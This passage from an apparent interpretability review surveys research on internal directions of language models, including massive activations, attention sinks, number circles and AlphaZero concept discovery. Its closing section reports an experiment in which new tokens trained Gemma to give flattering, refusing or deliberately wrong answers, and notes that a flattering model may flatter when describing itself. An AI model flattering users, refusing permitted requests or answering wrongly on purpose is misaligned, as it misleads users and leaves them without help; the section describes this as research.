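Researchers took some years to find this explanation. *BERT Busters* (2021) had already described outlier dimensions in BERT, which emerged early in training, at about the time prediction error began to fall. Macocco and colleagues mention later work in which removing extreme dimensions seemed to make BERT predict common words more often, the opposite of their own result. But BERT has a different design from the models they studied, and that work defined outliers differently, so the two findings may not concern the same thing.

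### Four numbers that a model cannot do without

Outlier dimensions are large for most inputs, while massive activations are far larger but occur at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that two coordinates in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, numbers 1415 and 2533, reach magnitudes of about 2,600 and 1,500, compared with a median of about 0.2. They reach these values only at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. For a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers the model holds at each layer are massive.

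Sun, Chen and colleagues changed these few numbers in the layer where they first appear, then ran the remaining layers as usual. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) and average accuracy on five sets of test questions.

| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Llama-2-7B accuracy | Llama-2-13B perplexity | Llama-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
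| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The models depend on these numbers being present, but not on their variation. A test that measured use only by setting coordinates to zero would rank this direction above every concept in the model, even though it distinguishes almost nothing.

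Massive activations at the start of a text barely distinguish one word from another. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put each token in the vocabulary of Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, at the start of a text. Massive activations appeared for 151,830 of the 151,936 tokens. Across the models they tested, the few exceptions were mostly rare characters that the models had hardly seen in training.

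Massive activations arise inside the model, so a search of the embedding matrix cannot find them, but they could dominate a search of hidden states. The largest activation in Llama-2-7B had a standard deviation of 141 across texts, which is small compared with its average but about 700 times the median activation. If it varies even roughly as much across words fed to the model one at a time, the difference between any two words will lie mostly along this coordinate, and the differences for nearly all pairs in the vocabulary will appear parallel. Placing each word after a fixed phrase, as Feucht and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

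### Where unneeded attention goes

Massive activations help the model control attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. Softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so the head has to put weight somewhere even if no earlier token is relevant. Models learn to put it on a token that carries little information, called an attention sink. This is usually the first token, because every later token can attend to it.

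In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by adding 1 to the denominator of softmax, so that the attention weights could add up to less than 1. In a small GPT-2 trained this way, the first token received 4% of all attention, compared with 46% in an ordinary version, and performance was no worse. They also trained a model in which the first ten tokens could all attend to each other, and a sink still formed, but at the fifth token.

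According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, massive activations turn the first token into a sink in the following way:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same fixed matrix to it in every text. This turns its hidden state towards a particular trigger direction.
2. An early MLP squares the component along the trigger direction and multiplies it by a large number, which produces the massive activations.
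3. Later layers divide each hidden state by its length before reading it. A few coordinates now dominate that length, so what remains is nearly the same vector whichever token came first.
4. Many heads give this recognizable vector a high weight by default.
5. A late layer adds roughly the opposite vector, which cancels the massive activations before the output.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute the second step in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They report that an approximation behind it holds for only one of the six models they examined. They trace the trigger for massive activations to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In Llama-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 for the first token of a random sequence, while every other coordinate was below 2. When they fed the MLP random vectors whose largest value was in coordinate 894,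 massive activations appeared. None appeared when they moved the largest value to coordinate 0 or 1742.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about how the spike arises, but much less about what it is for. A good way to test an explanation of what a direction does is to build that function into the model and see whether the direction disappears. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with explicit constant terms in their attention did not develop massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

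| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalization replaced by a function of each number separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention output scaled by a fixed gate | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Attention output scaled by a gate that depends on the current token's hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

A gate lets the model shrink an attention head's output directly. When the gate depends on the hidden state, attention sinks and massive activations nearly disappear, with no loss in performance. Replacing the normalization removes the massive activations but leaves the sinks, so massive activations are only one way to produce a sink.

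Model designers have started to use this knowledge. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) notes that gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, gives each attention head a learned number that absorbs unneeded attention. The paper treats attention sinks, these learned numbers and gates as three ways for a head to abstain. If people can replace a direction with a labelled part, it is hard to argue that they can't read it.

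### Directions that the output barely reads

The sinks also depend on a part of the hidden state that has almost no direct effect on the next token. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) started from an idea close to Uno's, that models might keep useful information in directions the unembedding matrix nearly ignores, where it would not disturb the prediction of the next word.

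Singular value decomposition sorts the directions of a space by how strongly a matrix scales them. Cancedda called the weakest 5% for the unembedding matrix "dark", which in Llama-2-13B is 256 of 5,120 directions. Filtering them out of the output of one early MLP raised the model's prediction error considerably, and the error stayed high until Cancedda restored that last 5%. Removing these directions should have done almost nothing if they mattered only through the output scores.

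Cancedda then swapped the dark components between texts instead of deleting them. This changed every token except the first, which is the same start marker in every text. With the swap, restoring the last 5% brought no sudden improvement. The sudden improvement returned when Cancedda filtered only the first token, so the dark directions matter mainly because they hold the vector that marks the sink.

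Removing other directions did less damage. When Cancedda removed 25% of the directions after layer 12 but kept the dark ones, the average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. Given a sentence about bear-watching in Alaska, Llama-2-13B produced fragments such as "the GS, the E, the S" when the darkest directions were filtered out, but wrote a sensible paragraph about grizzly bears when other directions were removed instead.

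Unembedding vectors barely vary along these directions, so the directions barely appear in word-pair differences. But whitening enlarges them, so a whitened search could still find a group of pairs that line up along one by chance. Removing that direction from the hidden states would break the attention sinks and have a large effect, which might lead someone to conclude that the model relies on the difference between those words. The partner test should catch this mistake, because shifting one word along the direction would not make the model treat it as the other.

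### Neurons that adjust confidence

Models also make their predictions more or less confident using directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen such directions among the 768 in GPT-2 small. A few neurons in the last layer write almost exclusively to these directions, with unusually large weights. Such large weights are surprising because training penalizes them and they seem to have no useful effect.

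These directions affect the output through normalization. Suppose the part of the final hidden state that the unembedding matrix reads has length 3, and the rest is zero. If a neuron adds a vector of length 4 in a direction that the matrix ignores, the total length becomes 5. The model divides by this length, so every score shrinks to three fifths of what it was, and the ranking of the words stays the same. If the best word led the second-best by 5 points, it now leads by 3, and its odds over the second-best fall from about 150 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

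Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this by holding a neuron at its average value and measuring the effect on the model's error, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it made a large difference for the six confidence neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect.

The neurons seem to limit a model's loss when it is confidently wrong. When a model detects repeated text, for example, its predictions become very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a passage of 100 tokens twice and held one neuron at its earlier average during the repeat. The entropy of the predictions, which measures their uncertainty, fell by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the same neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse and confident mistakes less severe.

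A similar use of length may explain many large activations. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers allow a model to rescale the rest of a hidden state. Adding a learned scaling vector before normalization reduced the model's peak activation from 1,960 to 988 and eliminated the persistent outlier in a single coordinate. As with gating, the model relied less on the direction once it had a dedicated component for the same job.

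### Features that are nearly always active

Researchers found the directions described so far by looking for large values or ignored subspaces. Sparse autoencoders find others. Most of their features are active on few tokens, but some are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many people suspected that these dense features came from flaws in the method.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from Gemma 2 2B's hidden states and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the model. Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's strength can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to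 represent both ends of one line.

Many of the dense features do routine work that people can describe. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Near the output, 21 of them raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter, such as R or M. In the early layers, some distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in", with an AUC of about 0.8. Others lie in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, and removing one of these features changes the model's confidence through normalization, as in GPT-2.

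Some dense features have no fixed meaning. One pair of opposite features seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues added each feature's direction to the hidden states and had a language model classify which topic the output had moved towards. It labelled 2–5% of the outputs unclear when given examples from the same text for comparison, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts.

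Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suggest that the pair works as a register, a place where the model keeps track of which of the current topics is active. A register's function can be described, but no list of words fits it because the words change with every text. People can read it only after seeing a few examples from the text in question. Alternatively, the direction may represent one abstract property that casinos and healthcare share and nobody has recognized. The researchers admit that they can't easily rule this out. The register seems more likely because steering brought up specific ideas from the surrounding text, but this evidence depends on the judgements of another language model.

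They explain less than half of the dense features. Even the pair that reproduces most of the highest-variance direction has no obvious interpretation. Some of the unexplained features may be mixtures of several ordinary features, or blends of dense directions that would be interpretable after a rotation. Nobody has shown that the model uses each of them separately.

### Why some of these directions are single coordinates

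Much of this happens along individual coordinates, which is odd. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that the mathematics of these models gives no coordinate a special role. Rotating all the hidden states, and adjusting the matrices that write and read them to match, should leave the output essentially unchanged. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, neither layer normalization nor the limited precision of computer arithmetic explains the pattern. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed it to Adam, the method most developers have used to adjust a model's weights during training.

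Plain gradient descent moves in the direction that reduces the error fastest, whatever the coordinates. Adam divides the change to each number by the typical size of that number's recent gradients, so its path depends on the coordinates. Suppose the gradient is (3, 0.1). On the first step, Adam scales both entries to the same size and moves along (1, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the problem unchanged, but the gradient becomes (2.19, −2.05) and Adam moves along (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates.

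Kaul and colleagues tested the explanation by training GPT-2 models with different optimizers. They measured the kurtosis of the hidden states, which is about 3 for a bell curve and much higher when a few coordinates are far larger than the others. Adam and RMSProp, which both rescale each number in the gradient separately, gave 140 and 70, while plain gradient descent gave about 3. Plain gradient descent also trained the worst model, so they designed a version of Adam that rotates the gradients first. Combined with the modified softmax, it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 with no loss in performance.

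That is strong evidence that the optimizer causes the alignment with coordinates, but weaker evidence on whether the directions themselves disappear. Rotating a vector with one huge coordinate spreads its length over thousands of moderate ones. Low kurtosis therefore shows that no coordinate stands out, but some other direction still might. A search limited to single coordinates would be quick and catch massive activations in most current models, but it could miss the same mechanism in a model trained with a different optimizer.

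*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that its developers trained on a trillion tokens without producing extreme outliers. Using Muon, a newer optimizer, was not enough by itself, so they also simplified the normalization and added a learned matrix after the embedding matrix.

### Whether any of them is a machine-only axis

These directions differ in whether they separate words at all, and researchers have checked some of them on much newer models than others.

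| Direction | Separates words in the token tables? | Best description so far | Newest models checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimensions | Yes, common from rare | How common a token is, in five of eight models | OLMo 2 13B |
| Massive activations | No | Marks the first token or early punctuation as an attention sink | Qwen3 and Gemma 3 |
| Dark subspace | Hardly | Holds the vector that marks the sink | Llama 2 |
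| Confidence neurons' directions | Hardly | How much to flatten the probabilities | Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B |
| Dense features | Some do | Position, first letters, confidence or current topic; more than half unexplained | Gemma 2 2B |

Only the work on massive activations and attention sinks clearly covers models from 2025 and 2026. Gemma 3's activations exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) extends the work to models that combine ordinary attention with a linear form that needs less compute. It is unclear how long these findings will stay relevant as more models use gating. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence for gating comes from a 15-billion-parameter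 model and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, well short of what companies now deploy.

None of the directions that researchers have explained is a machine-only axis. Like Smith's loop counter, these directions are hard to understand only in isolation. A direction is readable if it has a description that makes correct predictions, even if the description is a concept that nobody had before looking inside a language model, such as "absorbs attention that a head doesn't need". For example, "the first token of the text" correctly predicts a massive activation in Qwen3 8B for more than 99.9% of the vocabulary.

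Most of these directions also fail the alignment test, a search for word pairs with parallel differences. If a direction is constant, or the token tables hardly use it, there are no such pairs to find. The test therefore misses some of the directions that models depend on most. Researchers found those by examining magnitudes, weights and the effects of removing the directions.

The unexplained cases are better candidates, and the clearest is the set of 23 outlier dimensions in StableLM 2 12B. Setting them to zero cuts the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 30.2%, the largest drop among the eight models. The usual explanation, that outlier dimensions favour common words, doesn't fit. Without these dimensions, the model predicts fewer different words instead of more. With only these dimensions, it favours no particular common word, and its predictions are worse than with the same number of random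 dimensions. Macocco and colleagues leave this for future work.

The next step would be to set the 23 coordinates to their averages instead of zero. If accuracy recovers, they are constants like the massive activations in Llama 2, and there is no axis to read. If it doesn't, the model uses their variation, and nobody yet knows what that variation tracks. Frequency is the only description anyone has reported testing, so it is too early to call the coordinates unreadable.

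## Number tokens, whose directions became readable once a theory was found

Some directions look arbitrary until someone finds the right mathematics for them, as with the tokens for whole numbers. Many language models have a single token for every number up to several hundred, so each of these numbers has its own row in the embedding matrix. To some extent the rows lie along a line from small to large, but models also place each number on several circles at once.

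### Adding numbers on circles

On a circle of period T, the number n has the coordinates

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

On a circle of period T, adding one to a number moves its point by 360/T degrees, so the point returns to its start after T steps. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point, so the position gives the last digit. A circle of period 2 has two positions, one for even numbers and one for odd. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an explanation by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, gives the example of 17, which sits at 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on the circle of period 5, at 7 on the circle of period 10 and at 17 on the circle of period 100.

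Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle. For 6 + 8, the circle of period 2 gives an even number, the circle of period 5 gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the circle of period 10 gives 14, which is the same point as 4, so the answer ends in 4. A rough estimate of its size, from a larger circle or a line, is enough to choose 14 over 4 or 24.

A circle of period 100 could represent every two-digit number by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 14 into 13 or 15. Neighbours are 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10 and 180 degrees apart on the circle of period 2. Goodfire suggests that models keep the shorter-period circles because of this wider spacing, though it considers the question open.

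A straight line has the same weakness. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99. The fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.997), but for sums below 100, adding numbers along the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

### Evidence that models use the circles

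Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found the periods with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence of values as a sum of waves. They applied it to the token vectors for 0 to 520 in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. (A wave of period 2.5 also repeats every five numbers.)

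They then trained the model further on addition questions until it answered 99.7% of new ones correctly, and removed either the slow or the fast waves from the outputs of its layers. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (period above about 10) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast (period up to about 10) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

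Each filter removed every wave in its range, including those that didn't stand out, so some damage was to be expected, and the kinds of mistakes are better evidence. Without slow waves from the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without fast waves from attention, they were off by less than 6. This fits the idea that slow waves give the rough size of the answer and fast waves give its last digit.

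Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small on addition from random starting weights, and it reached only 54% accuracy. When they gave it an embedding matrix from a model trained on ordinary text, it reached 100% in all five runs. The matrix contains more than circles, though, so the experiment doesn't show which part of it helped.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the circles more directly in GPT-J. They fitted its hidden states for numbers with a curve they called a generalized helix, which combines a line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They then gave the model a sum, replaced the hidden state of the first number with the curve's value for a different number, and measured how much the score of the answer to the changed sum rose. The table compares this with other replacements.

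| Replacement for the hidden state | Rise in the score of the new answer |
|---|---|
| The real hidden state for the other number | 8.34 |
| Helix (line and circles) | 7.21 |
| Circles only | 6.83 |
| The leading principal directions, as many as the helix has terms | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. Removing the correctly ordered helix's directions from the hidden state did roughly as much harm as removing the whole hidden state, so GPT-J depends on those directions for addition.

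The circles are also readable in the sense used here, because they predict where new tokens fall. When Kantamneni and Tegmark left numbers ending in 3 out of the fit for the circle of period 100, those numbers still landed roughly where they should. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95.

GPT-J's number vectors contain useful information that the helix leaves out. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, while the leading principal directions raised it by 6.65. The helix also did worse on whole-number division by 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the exact step that combines two angles into one, but they suspect that the model uses an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The helix fitted the answer less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and Llama may use additional methods.

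*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) later reported the same kind of wave-like number representations throughout the layers of six models, including when the numbers appear in ordinary text instead of sums.

### Waves without digits

A periodic pattern alone does not show that a model has organised numbers by their last digit. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model it examined, from GloVe to DeepSeek-V3. The same patterns appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often.

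They therefore trained a linear classifier to predict a number's last digit from its token vector, and scored it on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 85 on a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, but did no better than guessing on an LSTM, an older type, trained on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger wave of period 10, but its vectors for numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that the ten groups overlapped.

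In another experiment, they replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies. The waves remained, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Some of the same researchers had worked on the 2024 study, so the result partly corrects their own earlier interpretation of such waves. It doesn't undermine the experiments that changed the model's answers, and the classifiers were nearly perfect on released models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. But parallel differences between number tokens could still reflect frequency alone.

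### What a word-pair search would find

Nobody appears to have searched number tokens for parallel differences, but the geometry of a circle determines much of what such a search would find. The table gives some differences on a circle of period 10.

| Pair | First number | Second number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 5 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| 10 → 15 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
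| 20 → 25 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| 1 → 6 | (0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−1.62, −1.18) |
| 1 → 4 | (0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−1.62, 0) |

The first three differences are identical. The difference from 1 to 6 points 36 degrees away from them, so the search would assign it to another axis. The difference from 1 to 4 is parallel to the first three but shorter. The direction of the line through any two points on this circle depends only on the sum of their last digits. There are ten possible directions, 18 degrees apart, so the search could return ten axes for what the model represents as one circle.

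One of those axes would contain 10 → 15, 21 → 24, 42 → 43, 39 → 36 and 58 → 57. The list looks arbitrary, though a patient reader might notice that the last digits in each pair add up to 5 or 15, and could use that rule to predict further pairs correctly. But the rule would not give them reason to think of a circle, or explain why a model would store numbers this way.

The other circles in a real model would split these groups further. Going from 0 to 5 changes an even number into an odd one, while going from 1 to 4 changes an odd number into an even one, so these two differences point in opposite directions on the circle of period 2. With circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 together, each of the 45 pairs of different last digits has its own direction, although the space has only five dimensions.

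The two scores for word pairs, OCS and PCS, would also be misleading. Counting up by one is the most natural relation between numbers, but on the circle of period 10 the differences 0 → 1, 1 → 2, through 9 → 10 point in ten evenly spaced directions. Their OCS is −0.11, which looks like no relation, even though every step is the same rotation. The pairs 0 → 5, 10 → 15 and 20 → 25 have a perfect OCS of 1 but a PCS of only 0.5, because reshuffling them into 0 → 15, 10 → 25 and 20 → 5 leaves every difference on this circle unchanged. They therefore look like only a gap between numbers ending in 0 and numbers ending in 5.

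A search program could catch this by checking whether several of its axes lie in the same plane. If they do, plotting the tokens in that plane would reveal the circle. Without this check, someone could easily classify all ten axes as unreadable, even though a different kind of description would make them readable.

But numbers were a fairly easy case because everyone knows their order. The Fourier transform depends on that order, and the helix had no effect when Kantamneni and Tegmark scrambled the order. For a feature that nobody has named, researchers would have to work out the order of the tokens from the vectors. Earlier work on circles in small networks also guided the researchers who studied numbers, so they did not catalogue mysterious axes first and explain them later.

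### Weekdays and months

Methods that describe one direction at a time have trouble with features that need two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, whereas latitude and longitude could be split because each can vary without the other.

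They looked for such features by grouping similar sparse autoencoder directions, then examining what each group jointly represented. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found groups in which the days of the week or the months of the year lay in order around a circle.

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. Along the axis through Monday, Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. The label "how close the day is to Monday" fits this axis perfectly, so the axis would pass a test of readability, even though Tuesday and Sunday have the same position on it. Removing the axis might do little harm, because the seven days still have different positions along the perpendicular axis, so a test of use could miss a feature that the model depends on.

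Engels and colleagues tested the whole circle instead. They asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, moved the hidden state for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle, and set the rest of that state to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about as many as it would get by guessing.

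Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers such questions by ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does the addition on the number circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, instead of turning a circle of 12 months.

The best evidence comes from moving part of the hidden state from a month question into an ordinary sum. When that state came from the question about August, the model answered the sum with 14, or sometimes 114. The transfer worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, and the model never answered with a month. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer's MLP. They could also change the month by moving the hidden state around the number circles,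 but only after making the circles ten times larger, so these circles may not be the whole mechanism.

This result is compatible with Engels and colleagues' finding, because the month circle can represent the starting month even if the model does the addition elsewhere. But it shows that an accurate description of a feature's shape can still suggest the wrong account of how the model uses it.

Even the shape is disputed. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases like "very early on Tuesday" moved the hidden state slightly towards Monday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the hidden state halfway to the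 next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring, with nothing meaningful between them. That seems right for weekdays, though it may not hold for continuous quantities such as colour. The seven states need a plane either way, so a single axis describes them poorly.

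Engels and colleagues also found candidates that nobody has explained. They ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 directions by irreducibility, and the weekdays came ninth, the years of the twentieth century fifteenth and the months twenty-eighth. They were surprised not to find more interpretable features, and could not tell whether some of the other high-scoring groups were features they had failed to interpret. The scores are purely statistical, so testing whether GPT-2 uses any of those groups would require a separate experiment.

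## Concepts that machines have and people lack

Researchers have made more progress with chess than with GPT-2's unexplained groups of directions. They extracted directions from a superhuman chess program without deciding in advance what the directions should mean, then tried to teach what they found to some of the world's best players.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search explores many possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the network that could explain why AlphaZero chooses one line of play over another.

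For each starting position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line with inferior lines from the same search. If z⁺ₜ is the network's activation vector after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the same for an inferior line, the concept vector v is the solution to

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. The condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high along v as the inferior line at every step. If AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

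This condition is much weaker than the one for an axis, which requires the difference vectors to be nearly parallel. Here, the difference z⁺ₜ − z⁻ₜ can be up to 90 degrees away from v. One of the layers they searched has 16,384 numbers, so some vector will satisfy the condition for almost any single position. Many candidates will therefore be meaningless, and the result depends on how well the later steps remove them.

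To favour advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters. One kept only concepts that another network could learn:

1. Find other positions in which the same vector v separates the preferred line from inferior ones.
2. As a student, take the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version's move in less than 20% of those positions.
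3. Train the student on some of the positions and test it on the rest.
4. Compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Students trained on a concept's positions did better on unseen positions of the same kind, but also on random positions, so the concept's positions may simply have been good training material. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the 20% limit. Earlier versions may therefore have already known many of the rejected concepts.

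The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each v in two ways, first from the main directions in which the network's activations vary on AlphaZero's games, then from the main directions for grandmasters' games. They kept v only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the better fit for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Passing this filter is fairly weak evidence of novelty, because a vector extracted from AlphaZero's play will tend to fit AlphaZero's games better anyway. Less than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

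### Teaching four grandmasters

The human test gives better evidence that the ideas were unfamiliar. Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

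| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Given the other figures, the spread among the 13 concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is less than three standard errors above zero.

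Unlike the experiment with student networks, this one also had no control using random AlphaZero puzzles, so the training may only have taught the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely because grandmasters routinely look for unobvious ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero used the bishop to provoke a pawn move before retreating it to the same square. Without the weakness this creates in the black king's position, White's later queen sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the grandmaster had not thought to combine them there. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero of four puzzles to two.

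Schut and colleagues describe this concept roughly as using tactical threats to achieve long-term and defensive goals. They say this description may be incomplete, and that it isn't obvious what the concept's puzzles have in common. The grandmaster still improved without any description, so people can learn a direction from examples even when it is hard to put into words.

Researchers could use the same approach on language models. An experimenter could show people 50 words with their positions along an unexplained direction, then ask them which word in each of several new pairs is further along it. If they succeeded, that would show that people can learn the direction, even though no one has described it yet. Someone might then use what the participants had learned to work out a description.

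### What carries over to language models

AlphaZero never saw a human game, whereas language models first learn from text that people wrote. Concepts that help predict that text are more likely to be ones people already have. AlphaZero's search also provides pairs of better and worse continuations from the same starting point, which ordinary text lacks.

Current language models resemble AlphaZero in that developers also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. In mathematics, a program can sort attempted proofs into those that work and those that fail, which would supply the pairs that the method of Schut and colleagues needs. Pierucci and colleagues mention that about ten thousand OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 2026. The solution came with a proof in Lean, a language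 in which a computer checks every step, so people can verify it without following the thinking behind it. A correct proof does not show whether the models used unfamiliar concepts to find it.

### New words for model behaviours

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model describes a word it has learned only from examples. They gave Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, new words by adding rows to its embedding matrix and training only those rows.

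The training set for each new word had 2,100 examples, in which a question ended with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" and the reply had a particular property. A word trained on one-sentence replies cut the model's average reply from 42.9 sentences to about two.

They then asked the model for synonyms of the new word and tried each one in its place. They also asked the model twelve open-ended questions about the word's meaning and had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarize the answers as an instruction. The table shows how far each method moved replies from the model's normal behaviour (0%) towards that of the training examples (100%). The starting word is the one whose embedding they copied before training.

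| Behaviour | Starting word | New word | Summarized description | Two of the model's synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | lengthy 13%, extensive 11% |
| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | identical 57%, precise 48% |
| One sentence | accurate | 98% | 98% | statement 86%, text 60% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | single 5%, solitary 2% |
| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | unrivaled 25%, unique 17% |
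| Refusal | single | 95% | 76% | nonfunctional 44%, unproductive 38% |
| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | tiny 24%, small 14% |

The summarized descriptions work well, so people could understand most of these new words. But Gemini may account for some of that success. A model that has learned to flatter may flatter in its answers to the questions, and Gemini could notice the flattery even if the model doesn't describe it.

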